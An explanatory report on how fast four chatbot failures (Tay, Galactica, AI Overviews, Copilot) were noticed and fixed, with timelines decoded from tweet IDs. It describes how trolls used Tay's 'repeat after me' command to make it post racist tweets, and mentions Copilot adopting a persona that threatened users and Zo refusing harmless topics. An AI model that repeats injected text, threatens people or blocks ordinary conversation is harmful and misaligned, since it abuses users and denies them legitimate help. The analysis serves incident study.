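# How quickly early chatbot failures were noticed and fixed: Tay, Galactica, AI Overviews and Copilot

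## What does it mean to say that a chatbot failure was caught quickly?

A chatbot is a program that answers people in ordinary language. Since 2016 several large companies have released chatbots, or search and writing tools that use similar technology, then taken them offline or changed them after users published the tools' offensive, false or threatening replies. Four of these episodes come up often in discussions of AI safety.

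Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked like a teenager, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. The company removed Tay within 24 hours because the chatbot posted racist, sexist and antisemitic tweets, according to *Incident 6* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI.

In November 2022, Meta released an online demo of Galactica, a language model for scientific writing. Meta soon withdrew it after users got it to produce false, biased and harmful text, according to the OECD AI incident monitor's entry *Meta's Galactica AI Pulled After Spreading Misinformation and Harmful Content* (2022).

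Google launched AI Overviews, which puts machine-written summaries in its search results, in May 2024. One summary advised mixing glue into pizza sauce to keep the cheese on. The Verge's *Google promised a better search experience* (2024) made this answer widely known.

Earlier in 2024, users of Copilot, Microsoft's general-purpose assistant, published exchanges in which a particular prompt made it adopt a persona that demanded obedience and threatened people who refused. Microsoft changed the product without taking it offline.

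People cite these cases because they suggest that bad behaviour in a released AI is noticed within hours or days and that the company can then reverse it. Often they mention only how long each system lasted. In *The rise and fall of Microsoft’s new Bing*, the scientist and entrepreneur Gary Marcus (2023) gave Tay 16 hours and Galactica three days, and wondered how long Microsoft's new search chatbot would last. In *How good/bad is the new Bing AI for the world*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one contributor listed as a good point that it is "really good for failures to happen publicly". The same reasoning supports iterative deployment, the policy of releasing AI systems in stages so that developers can correct the faults that appear in use before they release more capable systems.

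### The events behind a single figure

A figure such as "16 hours" combines the time taken to discover a failure with the time taken to fix it, and it leaves out what happened before the public launch. The example of a fictional company's assistant shows how many separate events a full timeline can contain.

| Event | What happens | Date in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Limited trial | The company opens the product to invited users or volunteers | 4 March, year 1 |
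| First bad output | The fault first appears in a reply to a user | 20 June, year 1 |
| General launch | The wider public can use the product | 3 March, year 2 |
| First public report | Someone outside the company describes the fault where others can read it | 4 March, year 2 |
| First press report | A news outlet publishes the story | 5 March, year 2 |
| Company action | The company withdraws, restricts or patches the product | 6 March, year 2 |
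| Recurrence | The same or a closely similar fault returns | 20 April, year 2 |

Detection latency is the time from users' first exposure to a fault until someone outside the company reports it publicly. Response time runs from that report until the company withdraws, restricts or patches the product. If the company takes the product offline, and users could encounter the fault from launch, the two times add up to the product's lifespan. Marcus's 16 hours for Tay is a lifespan, so it doesn't show how long each stage took. The first public report could have come after one hour, with Microsoft taking fifteen more to act, or after fifteen hours, with Microsoft acting in one.

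The start of the clock is the event from which we count detection latency. In the invented case, the latency is one day counted from the general launch, 257 days from the first bad output, and a year from the opening of the trial. The response time is two days whichever starting point we use.

The correct figure depends on when the fault entered the product. If the trial version already had it, the latency is one year because trial users were exposed for that long, even though the general public had the product for only a day. If an update on launch day introduced it, the latency is one day, and the bad output of the previous June came from a different fault. Outsiders can rarely determine which is true because they would need a history of the versions that the company ran.

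The number of users also affects how quickly a fault is noticed. Suppose 2,000 people took part in the trial and 20 million used the assistant on its first public day. That day would contain as much use as 10,000 days of the trial, or about 27 years, so a fault too rare to be noticed during the trial could easily surface that day. The one-day figure would be accurate, but it would reflect the size of the audience at least as much as how easy the fault was to notice.

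Measuring to the first press report instead of the first public report adds the time journalists took to find the story, which is one day in this example. Response time ends at the first action, whether or not it worked, so the invented company's response time is still two days even though its repair lasted only 45 days. The date when a failure recurs should therefore be recorded separately.

People who catalogue AI incidents also have trouble dating them. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) lists "temporal ambiguities" among the main editorial problems. Its example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty components came into use or when the harm to the families ended. The database also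 treats a repeat with the same causes, similar harms and the same system as a "variant" of the original incident. This is a sensible way to avoid thousands of near-duplicates, but it means that a failed repair may leave no new dated entry.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the European Commission's reporting template asks for a start date, an end date and a date of detection but does not formally define them. The end date could be the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped.

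### What users can see, and what counts as a repair

How long a fault stays hidden depends heavily on whether users can tell that something is wrong. A conspicuous failure is an output that an ordinary user immediately recognises as wrong or offensive, such as a racist tweet or a recipe with glue in it. A silent failure triggers no alarm and goes unnoticed by users, so people find it only through an audit, a review or later harm. A search summary that gives the wrong year for a court ruling, in fluent prose and with a link beside it, could be a silent failure.

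A single screenshot was enough to expose the glue answer from AI Overviews, but finding the product's error rate requires checking a large number of answers. The OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Millions of Misinformation Answers Daily* (2026), citing studies by The New York Times and the AI firm Oumi, reports that AI Overviews gave incorrect or unsupported answers in about 9–15% of search results.

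Engineers use "silent" in a different sense. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a taxonomy of faults in the infrastructure that serves language models, calls a failure loud if it triggers standard monitoring, for instance through a crash or an error code, and silent if the server reports success but the content is wrong. The four chatbot failures would probably all be silent by that definition, since the servers delivered the offending text as a normal reply. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) counts an incident as silent if no monitoring alert fired and it came to light through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. It classifies 19 of 36 public incidents this way. Conspicuous chatbot failures usually come to light through users' complaints, so the 19 are not a count of faults that users miss. People do seem to notice many failures that software misses. In the production system described in *When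 Errors Become Narratives* (2026), the most productive way to find failures that automated tests had missed was for a person to look at the product as a user would.

Repairs also differ in kind. Withdrawal means taking the product or demo offline, as happened with Tay and Galactica. A patch changes the filters, the triggers or the model while the product stays available. Partial restrictions fall between the two. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), drawing on *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), describes a spectrum that includes restricting particular users, limiting how often people can access the system, removing capabilities or features, limiting permitted uses, and shutting the system down completely. In one partial restriction reported in Tech.co's *AI Gone Wrong*, Google removed an image-generating feature from Google Earth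 within a day, after users had made misleading satellite pictures, and left the rest of the product running.

Outsiders can time a withdrawal more easily than a patch, because anyone can confirm a withdrawal by visiting the page. A company can apply a patch without announcing it, and the patch may block one wording of a prompt but not another, so outsiders have to take the company's word or repeat the test themselves. The glue answer was still appearing when The Verge published its article, so Google had not yet fixed it, but this does not establish the date of the repair.

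### How to date the events

The dates in incident databases are too coarse for measuring intervals this short. The AI Incident Database's page on Tay dates the incident to 24 March 2016, but a classification further down the page gives 23 March. That one-day difference is longer than Tay was online. For Galactica, the database's *Meta AI* page gives 15 November 2022 and the OECD's monitor gives 22 November, a seven-day gap for a demo that lasted three days. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 693*, on the errors in AI Overviews, is dated 14 May 2024, which is when the feature launched, not when anyone reported the glue answer.

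*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined three databases into a set of 9,001 incidents. Where both dates were known, the date a database listed for an incident was a median of 117 days after the harm began, and the middle half of cases ranged from 5 to 485 days. A database date is therefore a poor substitute for the date the harm began, although the reports a database collects are very useful for finding a better one.

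Company posts usually give the day of a launch or withdrawal but are less precise about the hour. Microsoft's apology for Tay, for example, gives the launch time only as "on Wednesday". Press articles carry a date and often a time of publication, and the events they describe must have happened by then. On 24 March, Fortune (2016) reported Tay's racist tweets, so the first public report appeared no later than that day. Time zones also matter, because Microsoft's headquarters near Seattle is seven hours behind Universal Time (UTC) in late March, and seven hours is nearly half the time Tay was online.

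Posts on Twitter, now called X, allow a much more exact method. X gives every post a 64-bit identification number (ID), which appears at the end of the post's web address and encodes the time of posting. WS-DL's *TweetedAt* (2019), from a research group that works on web archives, explains how to recover it. The time occupies 41 bits of the number, and after it come 10 bits for the machine that issued the ID and 12 bits for a sequence number. Dividing the ID by 2^22 and keeping only the whole part strips off those last 22 bits. What remains is the number of milliseconds since Twitter's own starting point in November 2010, and adding a constant converts it to milliseconds since the start of 1970, the count that most computers use:

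time in milliseconds since 1970 = whole part of (ID ÷ 2^22) + 1288834974657

For example, a post by Wikipedia's account has the ID 1888944671579078978. Dividing it by 2^22 (4,194,304) and dropping the remainder gives 450359504599. Adding the constant gives 1739194479256, which corresponds to 13:34:39 UTC on 10 February 2025.

The calculation needs only the ID, so it also works for deleted or private posts and for posts from suspended accounts. For posts from before 4 November 2010 the time is only an estimate, but this does not affect any of the four cases. *Tampering with Twitter's Sample API* notes that the time is when the post reached Twitter's server. *Announcing Snowflake*, Twitter's introduction to the scheme, gives the goal of keeping IDs in order only to within about a second. Neither limit matters when measuring intervals of hours.

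A post's ID may date the failure itself or only a later report of it. Tay's bad outputs were tweets, so their IDs show when the failures happened. Galactica, AI Overviews and Copilot answered on the user's own screen, and a user who wanted to report a reply had to copy it or post a screenshot. The ID of that post dates the report, and the reply may be minutes or weeks older. The first report may also have come before the earliest post that a researcher finds.

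### What the public record leaves out

Outsiders cannot normally see a company's internal alarms. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of production incidents in generative-AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitors reported the rest. Few such alerts become public. If staff had noticed the hypothetical assistant's fault during its trial and the company had launched it anyway, the public timeline would still show a report after one day and a repair two days later. The response would seem prompt only because the timeline omitted the months in which the company already knew about the fault. Private complaints sent through a feedback button or by email to support are also missing from the public timeline.

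The omission can also make companies look slower than they were. A fault that staff found and fixed before anyone posted about it leaves no public trace, so the quickest catches may be missing from the record. Companies seldom fill this gap by reporting incidents themselves. Of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues could match to the securities filings of the companies involved, the companies reported fewer than 2%.

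Deleted posts can make detection latency look longer than it was. If the first report of a fault was deleted before anyone saved its address, researchers will date detection from a later one. They can still date a deleted post if its ID survives in a link, an archive or someone else's list, as WS-DL did with deleted tweets that it could not find in any web archive. Deletion also affects the record of Tay's outputs, because Microsoft deleted many of the offensive tweets.

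The record also leaves out some failures. McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, explains that the AI Incident Database draws on the popular, trade and academic press, and that incidents with more reports are typically more damaging, more sensational, or both. The database's entry for Tay holds 28 reports and its entry for Galactica holds three. A fault that nobody outside the company recognised has no entry and no first public report, so it has no detection latency to compare with the others.

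## How did Microsoft's Tay go from launch to shutdown in about 16 hours?

Microsoft released Tay to study what the company called "conversational understanding". The chatbot imitated the slang of Americans aged 18 to 24, and people could talk to it on Twitter and on the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. Its replies on Twitter were public.

Tay's first and last tweets were 16 hours, 5 minutes and 48 seconds apart, according to the timestamps encoded in their IDs. Know Your Meme's *Tay AI*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of internet culture, links to both tweets. The first, a greeting to the world, has the ID 712613527782076417, which decodes to 12:14:39 UTC on 23 March 2016. The last, which reads "c u soon humans need sleep now so many conversations today thx", has the ID 712856578567839745, which decodes to 04:20:27 UTC on 24 March. TechCabal's *Microsoft created an AI bot and the internet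 gave it a crash course in racism* (2016) gives the time of the first tweet as 1:14 pm, which is Lagos time, while Know Your Meme gives 8:14 am, which is New York time. At Microsoft's headquarters near Seattle, the first tweet came at 5:14 am and the last at 9:20 pm the same day.

*Microsoft Silences Its Tay AI Chatbot After Racist Rants* (Hernandez, 2016) reports that Tay sent more than 96,000 tweets in those 16 or so hours, an average of about 100 a minute. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) puts the account's total at about 93,000 by the end of April, which may be lower because Microsoft deleted some tweets.

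### From the first tweet to the sign-off

| Event | US Eastern time | Time since first tweet |
|---|---|---|
| First tweet | 23 March, 8:14 am | 0 |
| Users of the message board 4chan start a thread about Tay | 23 March, about 2 pm | about 5 h 45 min |
| The game designer Zoë Quinn complains on Twitter | 23 March, 9:31 pm | 13 h 17 min |
| A Twitter user objects to Microsoft's deletions | 23 March, 10:50 pm | 14 h 36 min |
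| Sign-off tweet | 24 March, 12:20 am | 16 h 6 min |
| Fortune reports the racist tweets | 24 March, 11:07 am | 26 h 52 min |
| Microsoft publishes a full apology | 25 March | about 2 days |

Tay's first hours were mostly jokes and small talk, according to a later account in the AI Incident Database. Neff and Nagy note that journalists who tried the chatbot that day remarked that it could be rude and took sides. But rudeness was part of the character Microsoft had advertised, so a reader could not easily tell an early sign of trouble from the intended act.

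The 4chan thread opened on /pol/, the site's politics board, whose users enjoy provoking people and often post racist material. They began sharing screenshots of their exchanges with Tay almost immediately. Know Your Meme counts more than 15 screenshots and 315 replies in the thread. Many of their messages to Tay were about Hitler or Gamergate, a harassment campaign in the video game world whose main targets included Quinn.

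Tay went on to insult Quinn, who posted a screenshot with the comment "Wow it only took them hours to ruin this bot for me". Microsoft's staff were deleting tweets by then or soon afterwards. The time of the first deletion is unknown, but TechCabal reproduced a post from someone who wanted the company to leave the offensive tweets up as a warning about AI. The post's ID dates it to 10:50 pm, so the deletions had begun by then. Tay signed off an hour and a half later, and a banner on its website announced that the chatbot was "going offline for a while".

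Detection latency depends on what counts as the first public report. If the 4chan screenshots count, detection took about six hours from launch, and Microsoft took a little over ten more to withdraw Tay. If only a complaint counts, and Quinn's was the first, detection took 13 hours and 17 minutes and the response another 2 hours and 49 minutes. The screenshots fit the definition better because they showed the fault to anyone who looked, even though the people posting them were celebrating it.

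Know Your Meme reports that Microsoft was also changing how Tay learned during the day. If so, the company made its first fix before it withdrew Tay, at an unknown time. Measuring from the launch may also start too late, because Microsoft had already tested Tay with groups of users, on dates it did not give.

Press coverage of Tay's racism probably played little part in the shutdown. Fortune published its article almost eleven hours after Tay signed off. Other early reports, including those by Hernandez and TechCabal, are dated 24 March and mention that Tay had already gone quiet or that Microsoft had deleted its tweets.

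People noticed Tay's failure so quickly largely because its replies on Twitter were public and the users provoking it wanted an audience. They shared screenshots of its offensive replies, and other users learned from these what to try. Conversations on Kik and GroupMe were private, so outsiders know of the failures there only from screenshots that participants shared.

### How Tay came to post racist tweets

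Tay could produce an offensive tweet in at least three ways, and learning from users is the least well documented of them. The popular explanation, that Twitter users taught Tay to be racist, is therefore partly right at best.

Microsoft built Tay from anonymised public data and from lines written by a staff that included improvisational comedians, according to the company's description quoted by Snopes. Neff and Nagy explain that Tay, like an earlier Microsoft chatbot in China, stored examples of conversations, searched them for situations similar to the current one and ranked the possible answers. Microsoft told users that Tay would get "smarter" the more they chatted with it.

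Users could bypass all of this and get an offensive tweet by writing "repeat after me" followed by a sentence, which Tay then posted. The Verge's report, preserved in the AI Incident Database, noted that this let anybody choose what the chatbot said. Surviving posts suggest that a user came across the command at about 7:50 pm Eastern time, more than eleven hours after launch, and that instructions appeared on 4chan within minutes. After that, trolls needed no skill to make Tay post something offensive. The tweets appeared on Microsoft's account under Tay's name and picture, so a screenshot that left out the user's message made them look like Tay's own opinions.

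Tay also composed offensive lines that no user had dictated. When a user asked during an otherwise unremarkable conversation whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". This looks like the work of a program that joins words often found near one another without understanding the sentence. On launch day, a reporter for MIT Technology Review got an abusive reply with very little provocation. The reporter had expressed doubt that Tay could summarise an encyclopedia entry, since it had already failed to choose between the singers Katy Perry and Taylor Swift, and Tay responded by accusing Swift of rape.

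The remaining possibility is that Tay absorbed abuse from some users and later repeated it to others. Know Your Meme says this happened, and that Tay began raising the themes of /pol/ with people who had not mentioned them. Demonstrating it would require finding a phrase that one user fed to Tay and that Tay later produced, unprompted, for another. One outside attempt to trace the tweets found no such case. The lines Tay composed do not settle the matter either, because the material could have been in its data before launch.

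Gizmodo's *Here Are the Microsoft Twitter Bot’s Craziest Racist Rants* reported that Microsoft had deleted virtually all of Tay's offensive tweets, and warned that some of the surviving screenshots might be fakes. So nobody outside the company can count how many of the tweets just repeated users' words.

Microsoft's explanation changed over two days. The company first presented the trouble as a side effect of learning, saying "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate", and said it was "making some adjustments". On 24 March a spokesperson told Hernandez that the company had become aware of "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills" and had taken the chatbot offline. On 25 March Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, apologised in the company's *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016) and wrote that a subset of people had carried out "a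 coordinated attack" that "exploited a vulnerability in Tay".

Lee did not name the vulnerability. Journalists and other outsiders identified it as the "repeat after me" command, a reasonable inference because the command was easy to exploit and people were sharing instructions for it. Some also guessed that developers had used the command for testing and forgotten to remove it. Microsoft did not confirm either point.

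Independent reporting supports the claim of coordination. The Washington Post's account, also in the AI Incident Database, attributed part of Tay's behaviour to trolls from /pol/, and Gizmodo found numerous 4chan threads about provoking the chatbot. "Attack" may still overstate the planning. People in the threads encouraged one another and compared results, and a few of Tay's worst replies went to users who weren't involved.

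### What Microsoft had tested

According to Lee, Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse. The company built in "a lot of filtering", ran extensive studies with diverse groups of users and stress-tested Tay. Once it was comfortable with the results, it put Tay on Twitter, expecting to learn more from a larger group. Lee called the failure to prepare for this particular attack "a critical oversight" and took full responsibility, but did not explain how it happened.

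The purpose of Microsoft's tests may explain why they missed the "repeat after me" problem. Lee wrote that the company stress-tested Tay "specifically to make interacting with Tay a positive experience". Volunteers in such a study usually want the conversation to go well, or at least have nothing to gain from ruining it. If a volunteer had typed "repeat after me" and a friendly sentence, Tay would have repeated the sentence, and the volunteer would have had no fault to report. Finding the problem required someone who wanted Tay to say something vile, and many such people came from 4chan within six hours.

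The filters had a similar gap. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* notes that Microsoft had built in some protections, and Tay gave prepared, cautious answers on certain sensitive topics, but it would still discuss the Holocaust. MIT Technology Review reported that Azeem Azhar, an AI expert, thought Microsoft should have made Tay refuse or deflect messages containing words such as "Holocaust" and "genocide". Such a list would have stopped some of the worst tweets with little effort, but it would have missed the remark about Taylor Swift unless it also included words for sexual violence. Trolls can also usually find wording that a list omits.

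Microsoft also had reason for confidence because its Chinese chatbot XiaoIce, released in 2014, had attracted a large and affectionate audience. Lee presented Tay as a test of whether a similar program would succeed in a very different culture. He put XiaoIce's audience at about 40 million people, while Neff and Nagy, citing an article from earlier in 2016, give 20 million registered users and more than 10 billion conversations. People told XiaoIce about broken hearts and lost jobs, and it could comment on a photograph of a dog and name the breed. Comparing the two chatbots, Santa Clara University notes that some journalists called XiaoIce the "nicer" or "kinder" one.

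Neff and Nagy describe the code of Tay and XiaoIce as functionally similar but emphasize that they ran on different platforms. XiaoIce's users were mainly on the Chinese services Weibo and WeChat, which Neff and Nagy describe as less public than Twitter. Tay ran on Twitter, which was open and already had a well-known problem with harassment and pranks.

The comparison with XiaoIce shows that success on one network was a poor guide to safety on another. It cannot show which difference mattered, because the language, users, speech rules and underlying data all differed. XiaoIce may have behaved better than Tay, but fewer people would have noticed if it hadn't, because an offensive reply in a private chat reaches only one person, who may not tell anyone.

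### Was the failure foreseeable?

Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, argue that Microsoft should have expected trouble even if it could not have predicted this attack. Their argument concerns "learning software", meaning any program that changes itself in response to its interactions. An ordinary program's code is fixed at release, so testers can compare its behaviour with a specification, and someone who understands the code can usually trace errors that users find later. Learning software keeps changing after testing, so the public soon uses a different version from the one the testers approved. Its developers cannot know in detail what it will do, but they know that it will surprise them, and Miller and colleagues argue that this obliges them to limit the harm in advance.

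The three had argued this before Tay existed. In 2008 they wrote that not knowing how a program will eventually behave does not excuse the people who release it. In 2011 they said they would rather have artificial agents that were "boringly predictable" than ones that imitated human adaptability.

This is a good argument about software that learns, but the best-documented part of Tay's failure involved no learning. A program that never changed, with the same command, would have repeated the same slogans. Microsoft could probably have foreseen those tweets, because something very similar had happened the year before. Fortune recalled that Gawker Media had got a Coca-Cola bot, which reposted messages from fans, to post passages from Hitler's *Mein Kampf*. Researchers had also known for years that people swear at chatbots and try to dominate them. Joanna Bryson, an AI ethics specialist, wrote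 that Microsoft "certainly should have known better", since the established state of the art was higher. Her *Bot authoring is not tool building* (2016) also gave the company credit for owning its mistake.

Neff and Nagy collected 1,000 tweets about Tay, each from a different user, posted between 23 March and 6 April, and sorted them by attitude. Some people saw Tay as a victim, corrupted by the worst of humanity. Others saw it as a threat and compared it with the murderous machines of science fiction. Neff and Nagy argue that it is inadequate either to hold users solely responsible or to see the technology as out of anyone's control. They propose the term "symbiotic agency" for behaviour that arises from a program and its users together. On this view, Tay's tweets resulted from its design, the habits of Twitter, and users who had their own ideas of what a chatbot was for and used Tay in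 ways its designers had not anticipated.

That last point can sound like a defence of Microsoft, but it describes what the designers expected, whereas Miller and colleagues are concerned with what the designers should have expected. Neff and Nagy also criticise the habit of blaming bad users for a chatbot's behaviour, and they quote the designer Caroline Sinders, who called a bot that people can teach to be racist a "design flaw". They differ from Miller and colleagues on where a developer should have looked for the danger. Miller and colleagues locate it in software that rewrites itself, while Neff and Nagy locate it in how a particular program interacts with a particular crowd, which implies that Microsoft could have inspected Tay's code closely and still missed it. The contrast with XiaoIce supports Neff and Nagy here. Neither position excuses the decision to put an untried chatbot on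 Twitter with a command that made it repeat anything.

Miller and colleagues also consider human monitoring, especially in the first 24 hours, the minimum that professional standards required. They propose having staff approve each tweet before it appears. With that check in place, the public would have seen none of the abuse, and the trolls would not have known whether their efforts were working.

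At ten seconds per tweet, reading all 96,000 tweets would have taken about 267 hours, or 17 people working without a break from the first tweet to the last. Microsoft could have afforded that many reviewers. Replies would have slowed at busy times, but the company could also have limited how often Tay tweeted.

Miller and colleagues also ask whether Microsoft acted because of the tweets themselves or the outcry over them, and whether its staff or the public noticed the problem first. Microsoft's statements don't answer either question. Lee drew a different lesson about public exposure, arguing that developers need to improve such systems with many people and often in public.

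### The accidental return, and Zo

Lee had promised to bring Tay back only when Microsoft was confident that it could better anticipate malicious intent. Tay came back online by accident five days later, on Wednesday 30 March. It posted a joke about smoking drugs in front of the police, then began sending the message "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second. Fortune (2016) reported that Tay seemed to be talking to itself and several other accounts, and that the messages filled the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. According to Know Your Meme, Tay posted 4,200 tweets in 15 minutes.

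Tay was active again by 07:22 UTC, just after midnight in Seattle and six days and three hours after the sign-off. That timing comes from the ID of a user's post that Fortune reproduced. Microsoft took the chatbot down again and made the account private. It told CNBC that it had put Tay online inadvertently during testing.

The second failure was mostly different from the first: Tay repeated identical messages in a loop, which was a nuisance, and no organised group had to provoke it. Fifteen minutes of this output is weak evidence of whether Microsoft had fixed the original vulnerability. The episode does show that the company could not reliably keep a withdrawn product offline while staff were working on it. Tay never returned to public use, and in 2025 Laptop Mag's *Think Grok is bad?* reported that the account was still locked and dormant.

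In December 2016 Microsoft introduced a successor called Zo. At first it was available only on Kik, to people who requested an invitation, so its conversations were private and its audience was far smaller. Microsoft also filtered it more heavily. Wired UK called Zo "a censored version of Tay" in a headline listed in the AI Incident Database, and in 2018 Quartz judged the "politically correct" chatbot "even worse" than the racist one.

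Blocking whole subjects also blocks harmless conversation. A chatbot that refuses to discuss religion will turn away a user who merely mentions going to church, as well as one who wants to insult Muslims. Even with its filters, Zo told a BuzzFeed News reporter that the Quran was violent. Zo's failures did not lead to another shutdown within a day. Heavier filtering may be part of the reason, but at the same time Microsoft had also removed the public audience that Tay's users had played to.

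## Why did Meta take down the Galactica demo within days?

Meta took the Galactica demo down after two days, even though it had known about the model's main fault before the first complaint. Meta's researchers had already measured how often the model got references wrong, discussed invented output in a paper and put warnings on the public demo. Microsoft, by contrast, said it had overlooked the flaw that let users abuse Tay.

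Galactica was a set of language models, programs that learn to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) describes five versions, ranging from 125 million to 120 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Other developers mostly trained such models on text from all over the web, but the Meta team used a smaller, more carefully chosen collection. It held 106 billion tokens (words or parts of words), 83% of them from 48 million scientific papers. Most of the rest came from computer code, reference works, and databases of chemicals and proteins.

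Taylor and colleagues wanted to help scientists who had far more to read than they could manage. A search engine finds documents, but the reader still has to combine the information in them. The team hoped that a language model would do this and write literature reviews, encyclopedia articles and lecture notes. They used Galactica to help write their own paper, partly to suggest citations they had missed.

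Researchers from Papers with Code, a website Meta bought in 2019 that matches papers with their code, announced Galactica on the site's Twitter account on 15 November 2022 and opened a public demo. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, promised in a post that, given a line of text, Galactica "will generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything". The statistics blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science (2022) reproduced the post a week later in an entry about LeCun's response to criticism.

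### Why Galactica invented facts and references

The Conversation compares training a language model to playing a fill-in-the-blank game over and over. The game rewards likely wording, which is often true, especially on subjects that many papers discuss, but the model has no separate step for checking whether a sentence is true. Taylor and colleagues acknowledged that a model that stores information in its parameters may blend facts together. This is one source of hallucination, or fluent output that is false or invented.

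Galactica produced references in the same way. Each citation in its training data had the cited paper's title and an author's name between an opening and a closing marker. To cite something, the model generated the opening marker and then a title, piece by piece, without looking it up in a list of real papers. The most likely title was usually correct when thousands of papers cited the same famous work in the same context. On a less popular subject, the generated title could be a mixture of several titles, followed by the name of someone who really works in the field.

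The team tested this before the launch, and compared the model with methods that search an index of existing papers.

| Test | Number of cases | Correct, largest Galactica model | Correct, best search method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the paper that introduced a machine-learning method or dataset | 644 | 51.9% | 30.9% |
| Name the paper that introduced a concept from another field | 110 | 69.1% | 17.3% |
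| Supply the missing citation in a passage from a paper | 1,869 | 36.6% | 8.2% |

Taylor and colleagues presented these results as a success, and Galactica did do better than the search methods. But the largest model still gave the wrong reference in nearly two-thirds of the cases that most resembled writing a paper. Some of those wrong answers were probably real papers that the original author hadn't cited, so the figures don't measure how often the model invented references. Search methods, though, return real papers even when they are wrong.

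The demo's references were probably less accurate than those in the tests. Ross Taylor, the lead author, told Nathan Lambert in *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents* that the team had raised the demo's "temperature" to 0.7. This setting controls how often a model picks something other than its most likely next token. At zero, it always picks the most likely one. At a higher temperature T, the program raises each candidate's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At 0.7, three candidates with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% would change to about 69%, 26% and 5%, so the model would pick one of the two less likely candidates almost a third of the time. This variety can improve prose, but it can also introduce errors into a cited title, which has only one correct wording. Taylor said the team had accepted less accurate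 citations in return for better text.

Galactica was also a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. It lacked the later training that developers use to make a chatbot follow instructions and refuse bad ones. If a user typed a heading for an encyclopedia article on an absurd subject, the most likely continuation was an article, because an article nearly always followed such a heading in the training data. One user got an article about bears living in space. When the blog AI Weirdness prompted Galactica for the approved medical uses of Bigfoot's toenail clippings, the model listed leg ulcers, nerve pain and psoriasis.

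Anyone can see that those answers are wrong, but spotting other errors required some knowledge of the subject. In Xu's *Galactica* (2022), a chat thread among users of the proof-checking language Lean, the mathematician Johan Commelin posted the demo's description of the Liquid Tensor Experiment. Commelin led this project to check a difficult modern proof by computer. The demo described it as a 2007 Xbox 360 video game in which players controlled an alien named Rex. The game supposedly used Kinect, a motion sensor that did not go on sale until 2010.

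Commelin also asked Galactica for Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Galactica instead produced the statement that if an odd prime p divides aᵖ + bᵖ − cᵖ, then p divides a, b or c. This looks plausible but is false. For example, if p = 3, a = 2, b = 2 and c = 1, the expression is 8 + 8 − 1 = 15, which is divisible by 3, but none of a, b and c is.

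Galactica attributed some of its invented references to real people. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, asked it about subjects he knew well. According to AI Business' *Meta's Galactica AI Criticized as 'Dangerous' for Science*, Galactica gave him a nonexistent paper and code repository attributed to Albert Pumarola, a researcher at Meta, and the abstract of another nonexistent paper attributed to Thiemo Alldieck of Google.

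### Two days or three?

Published accounts differ on how long the demo lasted. Marcus, Fortune (2023) and VentureBeat (2023) give three days. Gizmodo's *Meta AI Bot Contributed to Fake Research and Nonsense Before Being Pulled* and AI researcher Andrew Ng's *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident* give two.

The Galactica launch post (ID 1592546933679476736) went up at 15:55:51 UTC on 15 November 2022. The pause notice (ID 1593259033787600896) followed 47 hours, 9 minutes and 38 seconds later, at 15:05:29 UTC on 17 November. Both times are decoded from the post IDs.

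| Event | Time (UTC) | Time since launch post |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with Code announces Galactica | 15 November, 15:56 | 0 |
| The writer David Chapman criticises its output on Twitter | 15 November, 21:44 | 5 h 48 min |
| Janosch Ortmann sends Meta a bad example | 15 November, 21:49 | 5 h 53 min |
| Papers with Code announces the pause | 17 November, 15:05 | 47 h 10 min |
| LeCun complains about misuse | 17 November, 17:21 | 49 h 25 min |

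The figure of three days probably comes from counting the 15th, 16th and 17th as a day each. MIT Technology Review's article placed LeCun's complaint three days after the release, but he posted it a little more than two days after.

These are the times of the announcements, and Meta may have opened or closed the demo slightly earlier. Ecosyste.ms' *Model API for GALACTICA*, an entry in an index of open-source software, shows that the team created its code repository at 10:30 UTC on launch day. If the demo opened then, it ran for at most 53 hours. Vice reported that Meta took the demo down early on Thursday morning, which is consistent with a notice posted at 7:05 am California time.

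Chapman's post, which Analytics India Magazine links to, complained about examples from the discussion site Hacker News, so somebody had already published bad output there. Ortmann addressed his post to LeCun, Meta AI and Papers with Code, attached a screenshot and wrote that he was "not sure this is ready yet". Detection therefore took at most 5 hours and 48 minutes, and the response came more than 41 hours after Chapman's post.

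### Objecting to a fault that Meta had disclosed

Meta had already told every user that Galactica could make things up, so those two intervals don't measure how long it took to discover the problem. According to AI Business, each answer carried fine print reading "WARNING: Outputs may be unreliable! Language Models are prone to hallucinate text." The News International's *Critics reject Meta-trained AI made to make scientific research easier* quotes another warning from the site, in capitals, against following a language model's advice "WITHOUT VERIFICATION". The site also cautioned that false text could look authentic and confident, which became one of the critics' main complaints.

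In their paper, Taylor and colleagues listed verification as future work and called it critical for any production use of language models. They also reported that the largest Galactica model scored 26% on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tests whether a model's answers are true. They described this score as low, although two general-purpose models, OPT and BLOOM, scored 21% and 19%.

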